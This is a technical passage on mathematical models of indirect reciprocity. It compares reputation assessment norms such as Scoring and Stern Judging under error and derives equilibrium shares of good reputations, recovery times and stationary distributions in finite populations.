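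The share of good players can differ widely from the rate of helping. Discriminators help in a fraction (1 − e1)g* of encounters, which is 84% under Stern Judging and 9% under Scoring. But pDisc players under Stern Judging also help 84% of the time, although only 8% of them are good, and AllC players under Shunning help 92% of the time, although 90% of them are bad. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, which calls g* the "standing" of a strategy, likewise finds that some stable norms have high standing but little cooperation.

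Discriminators have the same g* under Scoring and Shunning only because these calculations leave out misperceived reputations. Santos and colleagues include them, assuming that donors and observers each misperceive a reputation with probability 0.01. With this error, their formulas raise the share under Scoring from 0.10 to 0.16 but lower it to 0.09 under Shunning, where mistakes about bad recipients rarely benefit the donor and mistakes about good ones still leave donors with bad reputations. The share falls to 0.91 under Simple Standing and 0.90 under Stern Judging.

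Discriminators need about seven turns as donor to halve the gap between g and g* under Scoring and Shunning, compared with about two thirds of a turn under Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

### Mixed populations and the proof of convergence

Suppose that a share x of the population plays AllC, a share y plays AllD and a share z plays Disc. Morsky and colleagues write one equation for each strategy, because its players have their own share of good reputations. Discriminators under Scoring, for example, follow

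dg_Disc/dt = ε·g + e2(1 − g) − g_Disc,

where g is the share of good players in the whole population. The three equations depend on each other through g. Solving them together gives these long-run shares:

| Assessment rule | g* in a mixed population |
|---|---|
| Scoring | [εx + e2(1 − x)] / [1 − (ε − e2)z] |
| Shunning | e2 / [1 − (ε − e2)(1 − y)] |
| Simple Standing | (1 − e2) / [2 − e2 − ε(1 − y) − e2·y] |
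| Stern Judging | [1 − εx − e2(1 − x)] / [2 − εx − e2(1 − x) − ε(1 − y) − e2·y] |

Under each of the four rules, the share of good reputations is G_B/(1 − G_G + G_B), with G_G and G_B averaged over the three strategies. The average G_G is ε(1 − y) + e2·y under all four rules, and only the average G_B differs.

Morsky and colleagues use the Jacobian to prove that reputations reach these values. This matrix describes how each rate of change responds to a small change in each strategy's share of good players. If all its eigenvalues are negative, any small deviation dies out. For each of the four rules, two eigenvalues are −1 and the third equals the average G_G minus the average G_B minus 1. Assessment errors keep every G_G and G_B between e2 and 1 − e2, so the two averages can't differ by more than 1 − 2e2, and the third eigenvalue is also negative. Because the equations are linear, the Jacobian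 is the same everywhere, so large deviations die out too.

In this version of Staying, donors who meet a bad recipient keep their old reputation. The share of good players, g, has two equilibria. The equilibrium at g = 0 is unstable, and the population converges to the other, g = ε(1 − y) + e2·y, from any positive g.

The proof assumes an infinite population. With public reputations, the Markov chain for a finite population has a single stationary distribution as long as every update is subject to assessment error. Under these four rules, the average share of good reputations in that distribution is g*. Morsky and colleagues suggest that small populations might not converge to a unique equilibrium, but that concern seems unnecessary when reputations are public.

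Some rules that produce the same share of good reputations when everyone is a discriminator produce different shares when the population is split equally among the three strategies. The table again uses e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01.

| Assessment rule | AllC players who are good | AllD players who are good | Disc players who are good | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
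| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Simple Standing | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Stern Judging | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Under Scoring, discriminators have much worse reputations than players who help everyone, because they lose their good reputation whenever they refuse to help a bad player. Under Stern Judging, discriminators have better reputations than players who help everyone. Simple Standing doesn't distinguish the two strategies.

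### Rules that use the donor's own reputation

For third-order rules, write R_XY for the probability that a donor with reputation X who meets a recipient with reputation Y comes out good. Glynatsi and colleagues then have

dg/dt = g²·R_GG + g(1 − g)(R_GB + R_BG) + (1 − g)²·R_BB − g.

Collecting powers of g turns the condition dg/dt = 0 into the quadratic c2·g² + c1·g + c0 = 0, with

c2 = R_GG − R_GB − R_BG + R_BB,

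c1 = R_GB + R_BG − 2R_BB − 1,

c0 = R_BB.

The same equation can include implementation errors. If the donor means to help, R_XY becomes the average of the verdicts on helping and on refusing, weighted by 1 − e1 and e1 respectively.

With assessment errors, exactly one root lies between 0 and 1, for the reason Murase and Hilbe gave: the rate of change is positive at g = 0, where it equals R_BB, and negative at g = 1, where it equals R_GG − 1. The sign of c2 shows where the other root is. If c2 is positive, the curve bends upwards and must cross zero again somewhere above 1. If c2 is negative, its other crossing lies below 0. In both cases the meaningful root is

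g* = [−c1 − √(c1² − 4·c2·c0)] / (2·c2).

If c2 = 0, the equation is linear and g* = −c0/c1. Second-order rules always have c2 = 0, because the four terms in c2 cancel when the donor's old reputation makes no difference.

At the usual error rates, the leading eight produce only three values of g*. L3 to L6 have the same value already found for Simple Standing and Stern Judging, 0.918. L1 and L2 have a slightly lower value, 0.9175, because their bad donors try to help bad recipients and sometimes fail. L7 and L8 have 0.911 because under these norms a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad.

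The second root for L7 and L8 is −0.011, just below the permitted range. If observers make no mistakes and e1 stays at 0.08, this root becomes 0, which is the all-bad state. Without assessment errors, that state is absorbing under both norms. It is unstable in a large population, however, so any positive share of good players grows towards the other root, which is then 0.92.

For L7 and L8, the average share of good reputations in a small population is not exactly g*, because the equation contains g². With three players the average is 0.904, compared with 0.911 in an infinite population.

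The argument for a single root applies only to pairwise encounters in a population with one action rule. In three-player games the equation is cubic, and a cubic that starts above zero and ends below it can cross zero three times. Wei, Wang and colleagues found norms with two stable values of g in such games in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026).

### Tiny errors with large effects

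It is natural to expect that very rare errors hardly matter. For discriminators under Simple Standing and Stern Judging that is right. Their long-run share is

g* = (1 − e2) / (1 + e1 − 2·e1·e2),

or roughly 1 − e1 − e2 when errors are rare. It approaches 1 as the errors disappear, and 1 is also the error-free result.

Under Scoring the formula is

g* = e2 / (e1 + 2·e2 − 2·e1·e2).

The numerator and denominator both go to zero as the error rates do, so the limit depends on the ratio of the two error rates. If implementation errors are r times as frequent as assessment errors, g* approaches 1/(2 + r). It is exactly 1/2 with assessment errors alone and 0 with implementation errors alone, and it can take any value in between, however rare the errors are.

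| e1 | e2 | g* under Scoring | Donor turns to halve the gap, Scoring | g* under Simple Standing or Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.102 | 7 | 0.918 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 693 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.336 | 23 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 35 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 3,466 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0.990 |

In the second row, both error rates are a hundred times lower than in the first. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, almost all the bad reputations disappear. Under Scoring, the share of good players stays almost the same, but the time needed to reach it changes.

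If both errors are zero, the rate of change under Scoring is zero for every g, and an infinite population keeps whatever share of good players it started with. So g* jumps at zero error. A population that starts with 90% good players stays at 90% without errors, but falls to 10% if the two errors occur in the ratio of eight to one, even if errors are one in a million. Under Shunning, discriminators and AllC players have the same formula and the same jump. For AllC players under Stern Judging, g* approaches 1/2 as the errors approach zero, whichever error occurs. These are the four copying populations. The other twelve have no jump because their denominator, 1 − G_G + G_B, stays well above zero as the errors disappear.

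Another major reason the figure for Scoring is low is the assumption that donors who mean to refuse always do. If they instead help by accident with the same probability of 0.08, G_B rises to 0.0884, equal to 1 − G_G, and g* rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Under Shunning, accidental help leaves the share of discriminators with good reputations at 0.10, because helping a bad player doesn't earn a good reputation.

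Slow convergence is a further problem for models of Scoring, because modellers usually assume that reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. Morsky and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that each player may have many encounters in a lifetime. At the error rates in the second row, each player would need thousands of turns as a donor for reputations to settle under Scoring, but only a handful under Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

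### How often the record is near its average

The share of good players varies around g*, and in populations close to copying its stationary distribution has a known form. This form follows from a different description of the same encounter. Suppose the donor copies the recipient's reputation with probability G_G − G_B, and otherwise receives a fresh reputation that is independent of the recipient's and good with probability g*. This gives the right G_G and G_B, provided G_G is larger than G_B. Errors are then equivalent to occasional fresh draws that interrupt the copying.

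In this description, the number of good players rises from h with a probability proportional to (N − h)(h + a) and falls with a probability proportional to h(N − h + b), where

a = (N − 1)·G_B / (G_G − G_B),

b = (N − 1)(1 − G_G) / (G_G − G_B).

*A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) starts from the same two expressions for voters and balances the crossings between neighbouring states. The result is

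π(h + 1)/π(h) = (N − h)(h + a) / [(h + 1)(N − h − 1 + b)],

which is the beta-binomial distribution again, now with unequal shape parameters. In a large population with rare errors, G_G − G_B is close to 1, and the share of good players approximately follows a Beta distribution with parameters N·G_B and N(1 − G_G). Its density at a share s is proportional to

s^(N·G_B − 1) × (1 − s)^(N(1 − G_G) − 1).

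If the parameter N·G_B is below 1, its exponent is negative and the density rises steeply toward the all-bad state. The same happens toward the all-good state if N(1 − G_G) is below 1. If both parameters are above 1, the density has a single peak in between. N·G_B is the expected number of players who would escape a bad reputation if everybody were bad and each acted as donor once, so the all-bad state remains more likely than nearby states as long as fewer than about one player per round escapes.

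The exact condition for the finite chain is just as simple. The population leaves all-bad with probability G_B per encounter, and it returns from a single good player with probability (1 − G_B)/N. All-bad is therefore more likely than its neighbouring state as long as N < (1 − G_B)/G_B. For all-good the condition is N < G_G/(1 − G_G). Discriminators under Scoring with e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01 go through three shapes as the population grows:

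| Population size | Stationary distribution of the number of good players |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Peaks at all-bad and all-good, with all-bad much higher |
| 11 to 98 | Highest at all-bad, falling steadily towards all-good |
| 100 or more | One peak, between all-bad and all-good |

At 99, having no good players is as likely as having one. *Noisy voter models in switching environments* (2023) reports the same sequence for voters biased towards one opinion: the distribution first has two unequal peaks, then rises all the way to one end, then has a single peak between the ends.

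With 50 players, 5 are good on average, but the standard deviation is 6.3 and everyone is bad 26% of the time. If assessment errors are ten times rarer (e2 = 0.001, with e1 still 0.08), everyone is bad 87% of the time. The all-bad state is no longer absorbing in either case, but in the second, someone who checked the population at a random time would probably think it was.

With assessment errors alone, the two parameters are equal. At e2 = 0.001, everyone in a population of 50 has a good reputation 40% of the time, and everyone has a bad one another 40%. The share of good reputations averages one half but is rarely at that value.

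Under Stern Judging with e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, a population of 50 discriminators has about 46 good players on average, with a standard deviation of just under 2. Even at that size, g* describes the population well.

### Ants choosing a food source

Economists and physicists studied this process before anyone applied it to reputations. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, Kirman (1993) wanted to explain why ants with two identical food sources concentrate on one for a while and then switch to the other. In his model, an ant changes source either spontaneously or because an ant from the other source recruits it. He suggested that herding in financial markets might have the same explanation.

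Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*, write the model as follows. If x of n ants use the first path, that number rises at the rate

s(n − x) + r·x(n − x)/(n − 1),

and it falls at the rate s·x + r·x(n − x)/(n − 1). Here s is the rate of spontaneous switching and r is the rate at which each ant meets another. They add that the noisy voter model is the same process, and so is the Moran model of population genetics with two variants of a gene and mutation in both directions.

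The reputation chain matches Kirman's ant model exactly, with good players in place of ants on the first path. The recruitment rate r becomes G_G − G_B, the rate of spontaneous switching to good becomes G_B, and the rate of spontaneous switching to bad becomes 1 − G_G. Kirman's two spontaneous switching rates are equal, so his ants correspond to discriminators under Scoring with assessment errors alone, or to AllC players under Stern Judging. When errors make the two rates unequal, the asymmetric version of the model is needed.

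Calvert and colleagues use the ants to show how a deterministic equation can mislead. Their equation for the average has one resting point, an even split, for every colony size, but the simulated colonies split evenly only if they are large enough. In colonies of fewer than roughly r/s + 1 ants, nearly all the ants use one path at a time. The equation for g also misses the effect of population size. With assessment errors of 0.01, r/s + 1 is 99, the population size at which every number of good players was equally likely.

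Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020) found in *Schrödinger's ants* that the time a colony takes to switch between food sources depends only on the rate of spontaneous switching, not on how strongly ants recruit each other. A single ant that switches spontaneously can lead many others to switch. Similarly, the expected share of good reputations approaches g* at the rate 1 − G_G + G_B per donor turn, whatever the population size. If the only errors are assessment errors at a rate of 0.001, the influence of the starting reputations halves after about 350 turns per player, whether there are 50 players or 5,000.

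In Kazakevičius and Kononovicius's model, every pair of individuals interacts at a fixed rate, so as the population grows, each individual copies others more often but switches independently at the same rate. The shape parameters then don't depend on N, and two peaks can remain even in an infinite population. In the reputation model, by contrast, each player has one donor turn per unit of time whatever the population size, and a fixed fraction of verdicts are wrong. The parameters therefore grow with N, and the peaks at the ends eventually disappear.

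### Rare errors or large populations first

This dependence on N explains why papers can reach different conclusions about what happens when errors are rare. Some theorists fix the population size and let the error rate shrink, while others start with an infinite population. For discriminators under Scoring with only assessment errors, the two approaches lead to different reputation records.

| Assumption | Record in the long run |
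|---|---|
| No errors, finite population | All good, with probability equal to the starting share; otherwise all bad |
| No errors, infinite population | The starting share, forever |
| Fixed population, errors shrink towards zero | All good half the time, all bad half the time |
| Fixed error rate, population grows without limit | Half the players good at almost all times |
| Population grows and errors shrink, with N·e2 = 1 | Every share equally likely |

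If the population is taken to infinity first, g* stays at one half as the errors shrink. Moran and colleagues also find the result in the third row for their ants, where the distribution becomes two equal spikes as the noise disappears. If implementation errors are r times as frequent as assessment errors, the even split changes to 1/(2 + r) good and the rest bad. At r = 8, a small population with very rare errors is all good about a tenth of the time and all bad the rest, whereas in a huge population about a tenth of the players are good at any moment.

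The average amount of help is the same in both orders, since discriminators help in (1 − e1)g* of encounters in each. In the small population, however, long periods when everyone helps everyone alternate with even longer periods when nobody helps. In the huge population, people help in a small share of encounters at all times.

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the share approaches 1 regardless of the order. With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.01, 99% of players are good on average in populations of both 50 and 500. But the probability that all N players are good is 0.99^N, which is 61% for 50 players and under 1% for 500. The share is therefore a better guide to reputations in a large population than the probability that everyone is good.

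The error rate below which a population spends most of its time near all-good or all-bad reputations depends on who meets whom. With random pairing, this threshold is about 1/N, where N is the population size. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) found that when voters copy only their neighbours, the threshold also depends on the structure of the network, contrary to an earlier approximation that used only its size. Reputation models with random pairing could therefore give the wrong threshold for communities in which people mostly deal with the same few neighbours.

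## How a player with a bad reputation becomes good again

Under Stern Judging, about 92% of discriminators are good at any moment, but the group changes over time because each discriminator occasionally turns bad and has to recover. We can see how recovery happens by following a single player, Ada, in a population so large that her own reputation has no effect on g*.

Let u be the probability that Ada, if bad, turns good in one turn as donor, and d the probability that, if good, she turns bad. On average she needs 1/u turns to recover and then stays good for 1/d turns. In the long run she is therefore good for a share u/(u + d) of the time, as in the earlier two-state example. Glynatsi and colleagues derive the same share for a rare player whose action rule differs from everyone else's.

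Under Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the donor's old reputation doesn't count. Ada therefore comes out good with the same probability whether she was good or bad before, so d = 1 − u and her long-run share of time good is simply u. This one number is

u = g*·G_G + (1 − g*)·G_B,

where G_G and G_B belong to Ada's own strategy and g* to the population around her.

### Three ways back

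Ada can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient or by treating a bad recipient in a way observers approve of. She can also regain it if an observer mistakenly judges her to be good.

Under all the rules compared here, including the leading eight, a player with a bad reputation can become good again by helping a good recipient. With e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, an attempt to help a good recipient restores the player's reputation 91% of the time. How often she gets the opportunity depends on how many other players are good.

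With a bad recipient, the rules differ. The table shows the verdict on a donor who is bad to begin with, leaving errors aside.

| Rule | Refuses a bad recipient | Helps a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | stays bad | becomes good |
| Shunning | stays bad | stays bad |
| Simple Standing (L3), L5 | becomes good | becomes good |
| Stern Judging (L6), L4 | becomes good | stays bad |
| L1, L2 | stays bad | becomes good |
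| L7, L8 | stays bad | stays bad |

Discriminators always refuse bad recipients, so only the first column of verdicts matters for them. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) describes how a bad player under Stern Judging can "cleanse" their image by refusing another bad player, which theorists call justified defection. Bad donors who follow L1 or L2 help bad recipients, so the second column matters for them.

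Under every rule, an observer can misjudge a bad player as good, with probability e2. For a defector, this error is the only way to regain a good reputation under Scoring, Shunning, L1, L2, L7 and L8.

Approval of a refusal can also be a matter of degree. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, write q for the probability that the norm counts refusing a bad recipient as good. A donor who refuses a bad recipient then comes out good with probability

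G_B = e2 + q(1 − 2e2).

Scoring and Shunning have q = 0, while Simple Standing and Stern Judging have q = 1. If observers approve of one in ten refusals to help a bad player, instead of none, G_B rises from 0.01 to 0.108, and the long-run share of discriminators with a good reputation rises from 10% to 55%.

It is unclear where real people fall on this scale. Glynatsi and colleagues describe the evidence on whether people accept justified defection as mixed. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) cites experiments in which many participants seemed to judge donors only by their actions, which would put those participants closer to Scoring.

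### Rare players among discriminators

Now suppose everyone except Ada is a discriminator. The next table gives u for three strategies Ada might follow and, in brackets, the average number of donor turns she needs to recover. The Disc column describes the residents.

| Assessment rule | Ada plays AllD | Ada plays AllC | Ada plays Disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.01 (100) | 0.91 (1.1) | 0.10 (9.8) |
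| Shunning | 0.01 (100) | 0.10 (9.8) | 0.10 (9.8) |
| Simple Standing | 0.09 (11) | 0.92 (1.1) | 0.92 (1.1) |
| Stern Judging | 0.09 (11) | 0.84 (1.2) | 0.92 (1.1) |

Under Scoring, Ada would recover almost immediately if she helped whoever came next, as AllC does. But Ada is a discriminator, so she helps only recipients with a good reputation, and she meets one in about one turn out of ten. In the other nine she refuses, and her reputation stays bad. Sasaki and colleagues call a bad image under Scoring "contagious".

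Under Scoring, a discriminator with a bad reputation recovers with probability 0.01 + 0.90g, where g is the current share of good players. This probability is about 0.91 when nearly everyone else is good, the same as under Stern Judging, but it falls towards 0.10 as bad reputations accumulate. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the probability is 0.99 − 0.08g, so it rises slightly as more players become bad.

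AllC does a little worse than Disc under Stern Judging because about 8% of recipients are bad, and a donor who helps one usually loses her good reputation.

### How other people's mistakes help a defector

A rare defector under Stern Judging is good 9% of the time, nine times as often as under Scoring. It would be natural to blame careless observers, but they account for only a tenth of this:

u = (1 − g*)(1 − e2) + g*·e2 = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.090.

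The 0.081 comes from turns in which the defector refuses to help a bad recipient and an observer judges the refusal as the rule prescribes. The 0.009 comes from turns in which the defector refuses to help a good recipient and an observer wrongly approves.

In a population of discriminators, only errors produce bad recipients. Suppose observers never make mistakes, but donors who intend to help fail 8% of the time. Ben tries to help someone and fails, so he correctly gets a bad reputation. A defector then meets Ben, refuses to help him as she would refuse anyone, and correctly gets a good reputation. Defectors in this population are good 7.4% of the time, even though observers never misjudge anyone. If donors never failed either, there would be no bad recipients in the long run, and defectors would never be good.

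Assessment errors can make the defector good in two ways. Observers may misjudge her directly, or they may have misjudged her recipients as bad earlier, so that refusing to help them counts as good. With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.01, she is good 1.98% of the time, and each way accounts for half of that. When errors are rare, the fraction of time she is good is approximately e1 + 2e2.

Defectors also provide bad recipients for one another. Under Stern Judging, each defector is good 16% of the time if defectors make up a tenth of the population and discriminators the rest. This rises to 36% if defectors make up half the population, and to 50% if everyone defects. Sasaki and colleagues identify this as a weakness of both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, because bad players among defectors come to look good and can then exploit discriminators. Under Scoring and Shunning, a defector is good 1% of the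 time, however many other defectors there are.

### Telling a slip from a refusal

When Ada intends to help and fails, observers see the same thing they would see if she had refused on purpose. Under any rule based on acts and reputations, only what she does next can separate the two cases.

An honest discriminator who meets a good recipient tries to help and is judged good with probability 0.91, while a defector who meets one is judged good with probability 0.01. Both refuse to help a bad recipient, so they are then equally likely to be judged good. Only encounters with good recipients therefore help distinguish the two.

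This has a surprising consequence for the four rules. In the long run, as many residents turn good as turn bad. For discriminators under these rules, that means (1 − g*)·G_B = g*(1 − G_G). A defector has the same G_B, so we can substitute this into her share of time good:

u_AllD = g*·e2 + g*(1 − G_G) = g*(e1 + 2e2 − 2e1·e2) = 0.098·g*.

A rare defector is good about a tenth as often as a resident under all four rules, and for every value of q in between. By this ratio, Stern Judging is no better than Scoring at distinguishing residents from defectors, although both are good nine times as often under Stern Judging as under Scoring.

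Under Stern Judging, discriminators have a good reputation 83 percentage points more often than a defector does, but under Scoring the gap is only 9 points. Donors respond to these reputations, so the gap determines how much more help a discriminator receives than a defector. Whether that extra help covers the cost of earning a good reputation depends on the benefit b and cost c of helping.

The duration of a good reputation distinguishes a defector from a discriminator better than the number of recoveries does. Under Stern Judging, a defector goes from bad to good about 8.2 times per 100 turns as donor, slightly more often than a discriminator, who does so 7.5 times. The discriminator recovers less often because she is rarely bad. Her good reputation lasts about 12 turns, while the defector's lasts 1.1.

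### Looking at the donor's old reputation

A rule can do better if it depends on whether the donor was already bad. Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without penalty, but a bad donor stays bad after the same refusal. A defector who is already bad can therefore become good under these rules only through an observer's mistake, whoever she meets.

Sasaki and colleagues proposed a version of Staying that skips assessment when the recipient is bad, and it has much the same effect. The table compares these norms, each in a population where everyone else follows that norm's action rule.

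| Norm | Donor turns an honest player needs to recover | Share of time a rare defector is good |
|---|---|---|
| L3 to L6 | 1.09 | 9.0% |
| L1, L2 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| L7, L8 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Staying without assessment of bad encounters | 1.20 | 1.0% |

Residents are good 91% or 92% of the time under all of these norms. That is about 10 times as often as a rare defector under L3 to L6, and more than 80 times as often under the others.

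Under L7, L8 and Staying, an honest player with a bad reputation who meets another bad player usually has to wait for a later turn to become good again, but the delay is small because there are so few bad players. Under L1 and L2, she can recover immediately by helping the bad recipient at cost c, which seems a modest loss when errors are rare.

The distinction applies only when a bad player becomes good. A defector who has become good by luck can stay good by refusing to help a bad recipient. If the whole population defects, almost every recipient is bad, so lucky defectors often stay good for several turns. About 9% of players are then good under L1, L2, L7 and L8, compared with half under L3 to L6.

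Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm "sticky" if players take longer to lose a bad reputation under it. In a population of discriminators, L7 and L8 are only slightly sticky at these error rates. A good player is 9 percentage points more likely than a bad one to be good after the next turn.

### Forgiving without help

Recovery can also be easier than under the leading eight. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) identify sixteen other norms, the "secondary sixteen", under which a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good anyway. An honest player who made a mistake therefore recovers at her next turn as donor without having to make amends, but so does a defector. When errors are very rare, a defector in such a population alternates between good and bad from one donor turn to the next, so she is good half the time, whereas under the leading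 eight she would almost never be good.

Murase and Hilbe also consider norms that update the recipient's reputation. Under some of them, a bad player becomes good once a good donor has refused her, as though she had served her sentence. If a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each encounter, the expected number of encounters until a bad player recovers is

T = 2/(r1 + r2),

where r1 is the probability that she becomes good by her own act towards a good recipient, and r2 the probability that she becomes good when a good donor refuses her. The formula ignores errors and assumes that almost everyone else is good. Under the leading eight, r1 = 1 and r2 = 0 for an honest player, so she needs two encounters on average. If refusal also clears her name, she needs one. But a defector, who has r1 = 0, now recovers after two encounters instead of never.

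Forgiving refused recipients reduces the damage from mistakes. Murase and Hilbe measured how many refusals each error causes when all types of error, including errors in judging recipients, are equally frequent. Each error causes about 4 refusals under the leading eight and 2.5 under the best norms that also forgive refused recipients. The secondary sixteen are lenient too, but each error causes about 7 refusals under these norms because bad players refuse good recipients before recovering. Both kinds of leniency keep defectors out only when the benefit of helping is larger relative to its cost.

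## When the starting point still matters despite errors

If some encounters are exempt from assessment, the starting reputations can have a permanent effect. Even if no encounters are exempt, their influence can take far longer to fade than anyone could observe.

### Staying keeps all-bad closed

In the version of Staying that Morsky and colleagues analyse, the state in which everyone is bad remains absorbing at any error rate, because observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient is bad. But a population that starts with even one good player can never reach that state.

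Suppose all N players are discriminators. The number of good players, h, rises when a bad donor meets a good recipient and comes out good, with probability

h(N − h)/[N(N − 1)] × ε.

It falls when a good donor meets a good recipient and comes out bad, with probability

h(h − 1)/[N(N − 1)] × (1 − ε).

When h = 1, the second probability is zero. The last good player meets only bad recipients, so nobody reassesses that player until someone else becomes good.

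The states with at least one good player therefore have a stationary distribution of their own. Balancing the moves between neighbouring states gives

π(h + 1)/π(h) = (N − h)/(h + 1) × ε/(1 − ε),

which is the ratio for N independent coin tosses that each come up good with probability ε. The number of good players is thus binomial, with zero left out. Leaving out zero hardly matters for discriminators, but for defectors, e2 replaces ε and the difference is visible. At e2 = 0.01, an infinite population of defectors has 1% good players, but a population of 50 can't have fewer than one, so it averages 1.27, or 2.5%.

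So under Staying, the starting reputations matter only in whether anyone was good. Most population models would eventually reach a state like the one where nobody is good. *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2009) studies populations that tend to grow when they are small, yet still die out after an exponentially long time, because a long enough run of bad luck removes every individual. Good reputations under Staying also spread when they are rare, but no run of bad luck can remove the last one. If one discriminator in a million is good, the good share reaches half its final level after about 15 donor turns.

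L7 prescribes the same changes of reputation as Staying, but under L7 observers judge every donor, including a bad donor who meets a bad recipient, and can wrongly call that donor good. With e2 = 0.01, an all-bad population gets its first good player after 100 encounters on average. If there are 50 players and e1 = 0.08, the population is then 139 times as likely to gain a second good player next as to lose the first. If observers err but donors don't, the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues gives a long-run share of good players of 0.99.

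If e2 is one in a million, the first mistake happens after a million encounters on average, or 20,000 turns as donor for each of 50 players. Before that mistake, L7 and Staying look identical in an all-bad population.

No state becomes absorbing just because observers miss some encounters. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) notes that reputations then change less often. If the chance of missing an encounter doesn't depend on who is involved, rises and falls in reputation become rarer by the same factor, so the population takes longer to settle but its long-run distribution stays the same.

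### Where extra equilibria come from

If assessment errors can affect every verdict, the equation for g has only one root between 0 and 1 when encounters are pairwise, there are two labels and everyone follows the same action rule. Under these three conditions, the equation is at most quadratic because a donor's new reputation depends on at most two old ones. If any of the three fails, there can be more roots.

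Suppose two strategies coexist under a third-order rule. For a given g, each strategy's own share of good players is a ratio of two linear expressions in g. Adding the two shares, weighted by how common the strategies are, and setting the total equal to g gives a cubic equation, which can have three roots. Citing unpublished research, Morsky and colleagues mention that third-order rules can have two stable states.

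A three-player game also gives a cubic equation, because the new reputation can depend on three old ones. With three labels, two shares vary independently. Each has its own quadratic equation, and the two curves can cross at up to four points.

More possible roots don't guarantee more equilibria, as the work on three labels shows.

### Good, neutral and bad

Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, added a neutral label between good and bad. In their basic version, a positive verdict moves the donor up one level and a negative verdict moves them down one. The long-run probability of a positive verdict solves an equation that can have up to three solutions, but when everyone used the same strategy, all 512 combinations of strategy and assessment rule had exactly one solution.

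The starting point can still matter when a population mixes generous and rigorous discriminators. Generous discriminators help good and neutral recipients, while rigorous ones help only good recipients. If half the population is of each type and the rule is Scoring, almost everyone can be good or almost everyone can be bad, and either state maintains itself.

Suppose nearly everyone is good and one player slips to neutral. A rigorous donor who meets this player refuses to help and becomes neutral too, but a generous donor helps and stays good. Each neutral player therefore makes about half of one other player neutral, on average, before recovering, so the damage dies out. If nearly everyone is bad, a player who rises to neutral by mistake gets help only from generous donors, who then rise to neutral themselves. Each neutral player again produces about half of another on average, so the improvement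 dies out too.

Tanabe and colleagues started their calculation from 121 different points to find cases where the starting point matters. They set both error rates to 0.02 and found five mixed populations that were stable and cooperative. One of the five had two equilibria, with players helping with probability above 0.93 in one and below 0.03 in the other. The researchers kept only the first in their analysis.

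Murase, Kim and Baek (2021) later ran a much larger search in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, covering more than 33 billion combinations of assessment and action rule, with both error rates at 0.001. They allowed rules that use the donor's own label, and they didn't assume that neutral lies between good and bad. In most cases the population reached the same state from any start. Where several stable states existed, they used the one reached from equal thirds of each label, which they considered the most representative. A norm needed a cooperation rate of at least 0.99 to pass, so the choice of starting point could decide whether a norm with several stable states passed.

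The same search found norms that have a single equilibrium but in which the starting point matters for a long time. In 2,139 of the successful norms, good and neutral players all help one another, and their meetings leave the average number of each label unchanged, so only errors shift the balance. The neutral share tends towards about one fifth at a speed proportional to the error rate. At an error rate of 0.001, the starting split fades over roughly a thousand donor turns. Donors help players with either label, so the delay hardly affects cooperation.

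### Groups with a tipping point

In the 2026 group model of Wei and colleagues, three players each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot. The pot is worth R times what they paid in, with R between 1 and 3, and all three share it equally. Observers judge each player by that player's action and reputation, and by how many co-players have a good reputation.

Out of 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy, 128 supported high cooperation even when R was only slightly above 1. In all 128, players contribute if both co-players are good, and a good player withholds if exactly one is bad. Twelve of the 128 had two stable shares of good players when observers were far more likely to assign a bad reputation by mistake (probability β = 0.05) than a good one (α = 0.0001).

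All twelve make recovery hard when good players are rare. In the strictest, a bad player can regain a good reputation only by contributing in a group where both others are good. Take the version in which good players may withhold whenever at least one co-player is bad, and suppose nobody who means to contribute fails to. Their equation then becomes

dg/dt = (1 − g)[(1 − β)g² + α(1 − g²)] − βg.

The first term is recovery, which depends on g² because a bad player needs two good co-players at once. The second is the loss of good reputations through harsh mistakes. At the error rates above, the two terms balance when the share of good players is 0.002, 0.054 or 0.944. The lowest and highest shares are stable. The middle one is a tipping point, so a population rises to 94% good players if it starts with 6% but falls to 0.2% if it starts with 5%.

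The lower outcome isn't strictly absorbing, because lenient mistakes keep creating a few good players, although Wei and colleagues call it an "all-bad absorbing state" in one caption. More of these mistakes would remove it. In this example it disappears once α exceeds about 0.0007, and at α = 0.05 the only equilibrium is at 0.945. When Wei and colleagues also varied the implementation error, they found no bistability in the case they examined as long as harsh mistakes were at most about 20 times as common as lenient ones.

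The lower state can also persist after its cause is gone. If implementation errors rise above about 54% in this example, the upper equilibrium vanishes and good reputations collapse. Reducing the errors to zero doesn't restore them, because the lower equilibrium still exists. An error rate above one half is extreme, so a sudden loss of good reputations seems a more plausible cause of the lower state than a gradual rise in failed attempts to help.

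### Waiting for a rare escape

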